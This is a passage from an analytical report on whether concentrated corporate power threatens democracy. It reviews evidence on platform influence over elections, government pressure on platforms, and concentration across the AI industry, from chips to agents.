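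Basihos attributes about a quarter of the recent worldwide decline in democracy scores to rising market power, and nearly 42 percent of the decline in the United States since 1995. The largest 5 percent of firms accounted for almost all of the effect. Market power was associated with more corruption, more media bias and elections that were less clean, but had no significant effect on the rule of law.

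These studies make the centre's claim hard to defend in its original form, but the percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect. The method works only if the chance events affect democracy through market power alone. But a successful new product, such as a social network, could also change politics directly. Neither study isolates the effect of digital platforms.

### Government pressure on platforms

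The centre also argues that fear of private power distracts from the more serious threat of state coercion. States can fine or imprison speakers, which is harsher than a platform closing their accounts. Governments can also suppress speech indirectly through platforms. Fukuyama mentions reports that platforms removed criticism of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and pro-Palestinian posts about Gaza, and warns that users seldom notice such removals.

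In *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case against the Biden administration, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. In June 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The majority held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own judgment, had caused the removals. Platforms had begun to restrict such posts before many of the contacts with officials.

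Indirect censorship is hard to challenge because a platform has its own reasons to remove posts, so a user can rarely prove that an official's request made the difference. In May 2024, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the US Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that August that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed his company to remove Covid-19 posts, including jokes, but that the decisions had been Meta's own.

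Government pressure on platforms continued under the new administration. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an order against federal censorship of online speech. But in October the attorney general demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, and Apple did so the same day. Because Apple runs the only official store for iPhone apps, the government had to pressure only one company to have the app removed from it.

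The political scientist Erik Peinert argues that such cases are a reason to worry about concentration. A large company deals with the government through contracts, mergers and lawsuits. In a working democracy, these dealings give the company opportunities to gain influence, but a leader who ignores the usual limits can use them to threaten it. *The Washington Post* depends little on the federal government, but its owner, Jeff Bezos, has cloud and aerospace businesses with billions of dollars in federal contracts. Peinert suggests that this may be why the paper softened its criticism of Trump.

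His other examples include Meta, which loosened its moderation rules shortly before Trump took office, and Amazon, which dropped a plan to show shoppers the cost of tariffs after Trump called. In September 2025 Disney's television network ABC suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel after the head of the broadcasting regulator criticised him. The motives are uncertain in some of these cases. Zuckerberg, for example, may have wanted looser rules anyway. ABC put Kimmel back on air within a week, after a public outcry, so the company had to consider public opinion as well as the government.

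Peinert finds a precedent in Germany. In February 1933 Hermann Göring invited leading industrialists to hear Hitler speak, and Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, asked them for money for the coming election. These few dozen men could commit much of German industry in one meeting, and they paid. The regime later imposed ever tighter controls on them. *Antitrust and Democracy* (Crane, 2018) describes a harsher view, shared by the sponsors of America's 1950 merger law, that monopolies had helped bring Hitler to power.

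Peinert argues that if many independent companies had controlled these businesses, a leader would have had to threaten each of them separately. Events in the legal industry only partly support him. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened several large American law firms. Because the firms were independent of one another, four were able to resist by suing, and won in the lower courts, but nine others made deals with the government.

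Peinert would ban conglomerates, especially in media, search and social networks, even where they do no economic harm. Fukuyama fears what he calls "gangster antitrust", in which a government punishes its enemies using competition law that has political aims. His own plan, middleware, has a similar weakness because it would need an independent agency to supervise it. He said in 2020 that his group would have abandoned the idea if Trump had won that year's election, since a politicised agency might have done what the president wanted.

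## How much have platforms been shown to influence politics?

Whether a platform's owner could swing an election depends on how strongly messages, search results and feeds affect voters. Researchers have measured this in randomised experiments and found mostly small effects. Companies have also cut off apps, news or internet access altogether, which is a cruder kind of control.

### Getting people to vote

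On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of about 60 million adults' feeds. It contained a reminder to vote, a link for finding a polling place, a button for telling friends "I Voted", and pictures of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. About 611,000 other users got the message without the pictures, and 613,000 got no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues matched 6.3 million of these users to public records, which show who voted but not for whom (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012).

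Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who got the message with pictures than among people who got no message, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The message without pictures made no difference.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their close friends. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* puts the direct effect at 238,000 votes by applying the 0.39 points to all 61 million users. The researchers' figure is lower because it leaves out users whose details did not match a voting record.

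*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, when campaigns were already working harder to get people to vote. Among 15 million users matched to voting records, the messages raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44. That result depends on adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Without the adjustment, the estimate was 0.17 points, which could have been due to chance. The researchers estimated that the messages produced 270,000 extra votes, two thirds of them from friends of the recipients. Facebook employees co-wrote both studies.

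### How a small effect could change an election

Suppose a platform reaches 10 million people and raises their turnout by 0.4 points. That adds 40,000 votes. If 60 percent of the new voters favour one party and 40 percent favour the other, the first party gets 24,000 votes and the second 16,000, a net gain of 8,000. In general,

net gain = N × t × (2p − 1)

where N is the number of people reached, t is the rise in turnout, and p is the share of the extra voters who favour the party. If the new voters split evenly, the net gain is zero, however many of them there are.

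George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes. A net gain of 8,000 votes there would be about 15 times that margin, but all 10 million people would have to live in Florida, which then had about 16 million inhabitants, including children. If they were spread evenly across the country, about 6 percent would have been Floridians, and the net gain there would have been roughly 450 votes, slightly too few to change the result. In 2020 the smallest margin in any state was about 10,500 votes, in Arizona, and Donald Trump would have needed to win other states as well to win the election.

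An owner who wanted to help one party could do better by sending the message only to that party's supporters in close states. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has called this "digital gerrymandering". If the platform guessed people's loyalties well enough that 90 percent of the extra voters favoured the chosen party, its net gain would be 32,000 votes.

The 60 percent in the first sum is an assumption, since ballots are secret and neither study could measure how the extra voters split between the parties. The sum also assumes that the effect is as large in a presidential race as it was in 2010. With the 2012 estimate of 0.24 points, the net gain falls to 4,800 votes. The messages could also raise turnout among recipients' friends, though some of them would vote for the other party, and a rival campaign that noticed the messages could send its own. The two experiments show that Facebook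 has raised turnout, but there is no good evidence that it has ever done so for only one party.

### Search rankings

The psychologist Robert Epstein makes much larger claims about search engines. He and Ronald Robertson built a mock search engine and ran five experiments on 4,556 people. Epstein (2023) included their 2015 paper on the experiments in *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to a US Senate committee.

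Participants read short biographies of the candidates in an election, said whom they would vote for, and then had up to 15 minutes to look through 30 search results. Everyone could open the same web pages, but one group saw the pages that favoured the first candidate at the top, and another group saw the pages that favoured the opponent at the top. Afterwards they said again how they would vote.

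The first four experiments asked Americans about the 2010 Australian election. Most participants had barely heard of the candidates. Three of these experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each, and the fourth was online with 2,100. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 election there, with 2,150 voters who were undecided when recruited but knew the candidates well.

Epstein and Robertson measure the effect as the percentage increase in the number of people who support the candidate favoured by their search results. In the first experiment, 8 of the 34 people who saw results favouring Julia Gillard supported her before the search, and 22 did afterwards. Of the 34 who saw results favouring Tony Abbott, 23 supported him before the search and 24 did afterwards. The total rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 48 percent. By the same measure, the effect was 37 percent in the online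 experiment but only 10.6 percent in India.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects in *Watching the watchers* that this adds together gains for opposing candidates, although a real manipulator would help only one of them. She calculates that in India the favoured candidate gained between 2 and 4 percent of all the voters in the group.

The measure makes more sense when there are only two candidates, because each voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes. In the online experiment, the favoured candidate gained 25 percent of one group and 13 percent of the other, an average of about 19 percent. The lead therefore changed by an average of about 37 points, which matches the measure. But that figure is about twice the share of people who changed their minds. With three candidates, as in India, the measure also overstates the change in the lead.

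Zweig also explains the headline figure of "20% or more". Epstein and Robertson raised the Indian result from 10.6 to 19.8 percent by leaving out people who had moved away from the candidate the ranking favoured, arguing that a search engine could avoid showing such people biased results. Epstein also often cites a figure of 80 percent, which comes from one subgroup in the online experiment, moderate Republicans. Researchers who test enough subgroups will probably find a few extreme results by chance.

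Still, the order of search results does seem to affect opinions. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later study by Epstein's group, lists many full or partial replications. Almost none of the Indian participants mentioned any bias, though Epstein and Robertson concede that their question was vague and probably missed some who had noticed it. They also concede that the effect may not last. The Indian voters searched for less than five minutes on average and answered the final questions straight afterwards. The researchers expect repeated searches to strengthen the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

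In an article for ProMarket, Epstein wrote that Google has "likely been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The experiments cannot support this claim, because they measured the effect of rankings that researchers had biased, and Google may not have biased its own. According to the 2015 paper, nearly a quarter of national elections are won by margins under 3 percent, but a close result is not evidence that a search engine changed it.

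### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on its platforms. Meta's researchers took part, but the company could not stop publication, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed 23,377 Facebook users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, such posts made up 36 percent of what these users saw, compared with 54 percent in the control group.

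The change had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the other party. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation is a unit for how much people's answers vary.)

In another of these experiments, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' usual Facebook or Instagram feed with one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

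In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024) had people deactivate their accounts before the election. They report that this had close to zero effect on polarization and turnout. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but this result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

These results are evidence against the idea that changing people's feeds for a few months will change their politics. They are weaker evidence about the effect of having a feed at all, because most participants had used Facebook for years, and many had probably made up their minds about Trump long before the experiments began. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control groups did not always see the normal feed.

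An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people also cannot show how an algorithm changes what everyone else writes. If a platform rewards anger, politicians and journalists may write angrier posts, which people in every group of the experiment will see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* mentions this limit. Its experiment found that tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm left readers with a worse view of the other political side than tweets in chronological order did, but it measured reactions only right after people read each tweet.

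### X's feed

The clearest evidence that a feed can change political opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Working without X's cooperation, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on either the algorithmic feed or a feed of the newest posts from accounts they followed.

About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. The table compares those who stayed on it with those who switched to the algorithmic feed.

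| Opinion | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The algorithm did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. Switching it off had no significant effect on people who had been using it.

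Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then follow. Participants who switched to it followed more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If this is right, it helps explain why the experiments on Meta's platforms found no effect, since they removed the algorithm after it had already influenced which accounts participants followed.

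This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. The researchers also relied on most participants to report whether they had kept to their assigned feed.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Two other experiments changed people's feeds with a browser extension, which needs no permission from the platform. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight traits, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The extension moved these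 posts far down the feed for one group and added about 11 of them a day for another.

After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as these estimates. Differences of about two degrees are small on this scale, but they sound larger when Piccardi and colleagues equate each one with at least three years of the long-term change in American polarization.

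*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 Facebook, X and Reddit users for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or reasoning, another replaced some political posts with ones that supporters of both parties would probably value, and a third added news from a wide range of sources.

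Taken together, the five rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They lowered an index of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations, an effect so small that the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues could have missed it. The rankings had no detectable effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence. They changed only what people saw on desktop computers, and 3,739 of the 17,095 people who had installed the extension answered the last survey.

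Under the new rankings, users spent about 20 seconds more a day on X and about 22 seconds less on Facebook. A platform might therefore be able to calm or anger its users without losing much business. But neither experiment measured votes, and someone who feels two degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters will usually still vote against that party.

### What platforms actually show people

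Experiments like these show what someone who controls a feed could do, but researchers have to examine a platform's real recommendations to find out what it has done. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up accounts that watched either Democratic or Republican videos, and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks of the campaign. They found systematic differences in how much partisan content the two kinds of account received. These differences do not show that anyone at TikTok wanted them, because an algorithm that promotes popular videos could produce the same result if one party's videos were more popular.

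Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm raised conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 percent of what users saw, while posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 percent. But they also cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company, so the imbalance is weak evidence that Musk ordered it.

The evidence about Musk's own posts is more direct. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry because President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had got more views than his. Engineers then reportedly changed the system to multiply the ranking score of Musk's posts by 1,000, and many users found their feeds full of them. Musk denied that the company had boosted his posts above normal levels. Users could switch to the chronological feed but had nowhere to appeal. Outsiders might never have learned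 of the change if people inside the company had not been willing to talk.

The researchers Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts more than doubled from about 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Trump, and rose faster than views of other prominent accounts. X may have changed its algorithm, or people may have become more interested in Musk. The endorsement came just after a gunman tried to kill Trump, when political posts of every kind were attracting attention.

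### The removal of Parler

Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives. Some of its users had posted threats before and after a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google removed Parler's app from the Android store on 8 January, and Apple removed it from the iPhone store the next day. Amazon then stopped hosting the service, which went offline on 11 January. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler could not or would not deal with such posts reliably.

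Apple, Google and Amazon made their decisions separately, but together they took Parler, a social network with millions of users, offline in about three days. Parler sued Amazon, but on 21 January 2021 a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler found another host and came back online in February. Apple readmitted the app in May, after Parler agreed to stricter moderation on iPhones. Google didn't readmit it until September 2022, when Parler had already lost much of its importance.

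It is uncertain whether such removals make politics calmer. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* notes that earlier studies disagree, partly because people who lose one platform may move to a less regulated one and see more radical posts there.

### Meta's blocking of news

In February 2021 the Australian parliament was about to pass a law that could make Facebook and Google pay publishers for news. Facebook responded by blocking news for everyone in the country. It also blocked the pages of some health departments, emergency services and charities, which it said was a mistake. Five days later the government agreed to amend the law to make ministers consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the strictest rules to it. Facebook restored the news and signed deals with several publishers. In 2024 it said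 it would not renew them.

Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there in August. Wildfires forced thousands of people from their homes that month, and the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, criticised Meta for keeping the block. The government did not give in to Meta. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found a year later that the country's news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on the two platforms.

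In both countries Meta made the decision, and publishers had no independent body that could reverse it, though governments could bargain with Meta or change the law. Meta and the publishers also depended on each other unequally. Nyhan and colleagues found that news made up 6.7 percent of what the median American user saw on Facebook in 2020. If Canadians' feeds were similar, Meta could remove news without losing much of what users saw, while a small local paper could lose its main way of reaching readers.

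Meta's defenders can reasonably reply that a company should be free to stop offering something when a law makes it more expensive. But the Australian case also shows how much bargaining power that option gives a company.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, gives its owner infrastructural power similar to that of a digital platform, though it is not one in the sense used here. Ukraine's army came to rely on it after Russia's invasion in February 2022. That September, Ukrainian officials asked Musk to provide coverage near Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and he refused. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had switched off existing coverage, but he corrected this after publication.

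In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that same autumn, and that troops had lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The company's restrictions on using Starlink to control drones are less disputed, since its president, Gwynne Shotwell, confirmed them in February 2023.

Ukraine could appeal only to Musk and his company, or ask the American government to press them. In June 2023 the US Defense Department announced a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which made it less dependent on the company's goodwill. Musk's refusal may have been prudent, since he feared that the attack would lead Russia to escalate. But either choice would have been a decision about the war by someone whom neither Ukrainians nor Americans had elected.

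### Small effects and blunt powers

A secret change to a feed is hard to detect, but its effect is uncertain, and the owner cannot know in advance whether an election will be close enough for it to matter. Cutting off a service immediately affects everyone who depends on it, but it is also obvious, so those affected can look for another host, pass a law or sign a contract. Large cut-offs are rare, perhaps because the company would lose money or goodwill. But a government that fears a cut-off may give in before one happens, just as many sellers avoid conflict with the platforms they depend on.

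The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few months, so they do not set a firm upper limit on persuasion. None could test the effect of a slight bias across a whole country over ten years. That effect might grow over time, or rival media and people's own experience might cancel it out. On present evidence, a company that wanted something from a government would probably get more by threatening to withdraw a service, as Facebook did in Australia, than by trying to change how people vote.

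## Is the AI industry concentrating in the same way?

A threat to withdraw a service works best on customers who have no alternative. Whether an AI company could make such a threat depends on which part of the industry it is in, because some parts have dozens of competing firms and others have almost none. When the boot shop's owner asks a chatbot to write a product description, her request goes through an app to an AI model, which runs on chips in a cloud company's data centre. One firm designed those chips, another manufactured them, and a third built the equipment in the factory.

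### From chip factories to AI agents

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds strong concentration in chips and cloud computing but lively competition among model developers. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users, in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*. The table combines their figures with others, starting at the bottom of the supply chain. GPUs, or graphics processors, are the chips that do most AI calculations.

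| Layer | Serious competitors | Largest shares | Main barrier to entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | One in the most advanced lithography | ASML: 100% | Decades of development |
| Chip manufacture | Three: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC: about 70% of contract manufacturing (2025) | Factories that cost $20 billion or more |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and a few cloud companies | Nvidia: 90% of GPUs (2023) | Customers' software fits Nvidia's chips |
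| Cloud computing | Three large, several smaller | AWS 28%, Azure 21%, Google 14% (2026) | Cost of data centres |
| Frontier models | Eight developers, by the OECD's measure (2026) | No reliable figures | Cost of computing power |
| AI agents | Three large, at least six smaller | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: over 84% together (May 2026) | Reaching users |

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each costs roughly $200 million. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from shipping these machines to China, so the monopoly has so far given more power to governments than to ASML.

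Nvidia's 90 percent share overstates its hold on AI, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which are not GPUs. Only very large buyers can afford this. A start-up that has written its software for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of it to switch to other chips.

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre requires $38 billion up front, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil* cites a similar estimate for four of them, equal to 2.1 percent of American GDP, compared with about 2 percent for railway building in the 1850s.

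We can calculate a minimum Herfindahl-Hirschman index for agents without knowing each firm's share. If three firms split 84 percent of the market equally, their squared shares add up to 3 × 28² = 2,352, and any unequal split gives a higher total. That minimum is well above the level at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated.

A small company can start selling AI agents fairly easily because it can build them on someone else's model. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* (2026) finds that growing is harder. Google can put its agent on Android phones and in Gmail, while a newcomer has to pay to reach each user.

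### Turnover among the leading models

The eight developers counted by the OECD are those with models on what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best performance available at each price. Suppose model A scores 90 on a set of tests and costs $10 for a given amount of text, B scores 70 and costs $1, and C scores 65 and costs $2. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B scores higher and costs less.

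The number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years. Developers rarely stayed there for more than a few months, and both established technology companies and specialised AI labs have lost their places. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers offering language models of this kind rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453.

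Google, by contrast, has led web search for more than two decades. But a developer can reach the economic frontier with a cheap model of middling quality, so the count of eight does not mean that eight companies can build the most capable model. The count also does not show how many customers each company has, and the OECD acknowledges that market shares are hard to find.

Almost all the leading models come from the United States or China, so a Brazilian hospital can choose among several competing developers and still depend on a foreign government's export policy. The OECD warns that countries that rely on foreign models risk higher prices, interruptions and selective access, even if they gain a great deal from using AI.

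### Do the same mechanisms apply?

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology companies are using the computing power, data and distribution that made them dominant online to dominate AI too. Some of the mechanisms behind large platforms also apply to AI, but not all are as strong there.

Network effects look weaker in AI than on digital platforms. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter gains little from its other users, so people can switch to a better model one at a time, whereas the entrant in the messaging example needed users to move together. Agents could bring network effects back if shops adapt their websites to the most popular agent, because that agent would then work better for shoppers, and its popularity would give more shops a reason to adapt.

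Capital needs are far greater in AI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion, the yearly running cost of the imaginary online service, in about nine days.

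AI chatbots also cost more to run than search engines. An extra search costs Google very little, but every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity, and the Autorité de la concurrence says the total cost of running agents substantially exceeds the cost of training. Suppose a chatbot company has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, earns $20 per user and spends $12 per user on computing. It needs 125 million users to break even. A rival with the same fixed costs and revenue per user, but a model that costs only $2 per user to run, needs about 56 million. An efficient newcomer therefore has a chance to compete that it would not have in search, provided that it can raise enough money to cover its fixed costs.

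User data matters too, but the evidence for this is weaker than in search. OpenAI had far more chatbot users than anyone else for years, and competitors still caught up with its models. The OECD mentions another possible feedback loop, in which a company uses its best model to develop the next one. This would give the company an advantage even if it had few customers.

How hard it is to switch AI models depends on the customer. A software firm that pays for a model by the amount of text it processes can often send its requests to another model within days. A person whose agent has stored years of preferences, contacts and past purchases would lose more by switching.

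Model developers also have a conflict of interest much like Amazon's, because they sell to companies they compete with. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to its models for Windsurf, a coding tool that competes with its own, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy the company. Windsurf could offer its users other models, including Google's, so the cut hurt it but didn't close it down. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes neutrality rules for cases like this.

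A developer can also decide who gets its best model first. The OECD gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos models, which Anthropic initially released only to selected organisations for cybersecurity reasons. The OECD worries that such early access gives large established companies an undue advantage. The security reason may be sound, but competitors without access are still at a disadvantage.

### Falling costs and open-weight models

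The strongest evidence against a lasting monopoly is how quickly AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

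Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter on average. At that rate, the cost after a year is about 8 percent (0.53⁴) of the original, a 13-fold fall. The cost of DNA sequencing also fell quickly, but it took about four times as long to fall that much.

Other measures give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier study that found prices falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another that found annual falls of about 24-fold on one mathematics test and 3-fold on a harder one. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, which is only about a halving each year. The OECD tracks prices across the market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest model that can reach a given score, so a customer who never switches models may see much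 less of the saving.

A company's bill can also rise while prices fall, because agents use much more text per task than chatbots do. If the price falls by 80 percent but each task uses ten times as much text, the task costs twice as much.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, put further pressure on prices. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have released many of the best ones. Once such a model is public, any cloud company can offer it, and its developer cannot cut off people who already have a copy. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most capable models.

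The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that open models threaten the leading companies as much as this suggests. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A free model saves a customer little if a leading company's equivalent costs almost nothing to run.

A fixed level of AI ability is getting cheaper, while staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. How concentrated the industry becomes therefore depends heavily on how many customers need the best model. A boot shop can answer customers' emails with last year's model, but a bank defending itself against criminals who have this year's may not be able to wait. If most customers are like the shop, there is room for many suppliers, but if most are like the bank, they will stay with the few companies that can afford to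 remain at the frontier.

Open models also do less to spread power in cloud computing and chips. The larger ones need data-centre chips, so a firm that switches from OpenAI's model to a Chinese one may still rent its servers from Azure. The supply of new Chinese models is also uncertain. The companies may stop publishing them, and Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors.

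### Cloud companies' stakes in AI labs

High capital costs have pushed new AI labs towards the companies that already own data centres. By late 2025 Microsoft owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, in which Google also had a stake. In January 2025 the FTC's staff reported that such deals required the labs to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud services, and gave the investors some rights to be consulted or to influence decisions.

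Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab must spend $8 billion of it on that company's servers. The investor gets a stake in the lab and a very large customer, and a rival cloud company cannot win that business by offering a lower price.

Owning a stake in a rival can also weaken a company's motive to compete. If Microsoft loses a customer to OpenAI who would bring either company $100 in profit, a 27 percent stake in OpenAI entitles Microsoft to $27 of that profit. Microsoft still does better by keeping the customer, but it gains $73 by doing so instead of $100. The French authority asks regulators to be particularly vigilant about such investments.

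Cloud companies have also absorbed labs without buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. This affected competition much as a takeover would have, because Inflection stopped trying to build a leading chatbot.

The investments have also increased competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have challenged Google without billions of dollars from outside investors. Both labs have also become less dependent on a single investor. Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's clouds and agreed in November 2025 to buy computing from Microsoft, and OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon the same month. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority had decided that Microsoft influenced OpenAI but did not control it. A lab that can move between clouds has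 more bargaining power, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft own most of the clouds it could use.

### Agents as the next gatekeepers

Colville (2026) writes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that all the major AI companies have released personal agents for consumers since mid-2026. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and published the report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) in November. Colville expects these companies to try to get people to use one assistant to shop, book holidays, read news, deal with government and talk to friends. If one or a few agents dominated, their owners could charge sellers high commissions, favour advertisers, or set prices based on what they know about each buyer.

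A shopper who asks an AI agent for walking boots might see three pairs, or let the agent buy a pair without seeing any. On Amazon, she can still click through to the fifth page of results. If she buys through the agent, the boot shop also loses the record of what she looked at, which it could have used to improve its website.

How much an agent could charge depends on the shop's alternatives. In the earlier example, the shop keeps $10 on a pair of boots sold through Amazon and $15 on a pair sold through its own site. An agent that sends buyers to the shop's site could charge up to $5 per pair before the shop would prefer the Amazon sale. If most shoppers stopped browsing and used that one agent, the shop's alternative would be no sale, and the agent could charge nearly $15.

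AI agents might weaken Amazon before they become gatekeepers themselves. FitzGerald (2026) describes in *The Corner Newsletter* how Amazon has sued to keep the AI company Perplexity's shopping agents off its website. In *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish two dangers: existing platforms may shut agents out, and powerful agents may shut out others. They consider the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) surprisingly well suited to the first.

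Established companies have a head start in connecting agents to other services. Colville counts 29 Google products tied to Google's assistant, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and 18 Microsoft products tied to Copilot. These connections matter because an agent with access to someone's calendar is more useful than a slightly more capable agent without it.

The Autorité de la concurrence reports that less than 5 percent of traffic to online shops comes from AI agents, but that the share could reach 20 to 25 percent by 2030. Even at 25 percent, an agent with 60 percent of that traffic would bring a typical shop 15 percent of its visitors. The boot shop makes nearly half its sales through Amazon, so on this forecast no agent would matter as much to it by 2030 as Amazon does now, though such forecasts are very uncertain.

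News publishers may be in trouble sooner. *Civic Information Architecture* (Zuckerman, 2026) argues that the move from search to AI is making journalism's financial problems worse, while governments attack its independence and large platforms retreat from fact-checking. If an agent uses a local paper's article to tell the shop's owner about a road closure, she may never open the article, and the paper would lose the revenue from her visit. This concern is separate from bias, because even agents that summarise the news fairly could lead to fewer reporters.

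The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) sees AI companies competing intensely over assistants and rapidly releasing new models to gain the lead. This competition protects users only as long as they can switch away from an assistant. Colville says the risks are lower in a competitive market because people can abandon an agent that treats them badly.

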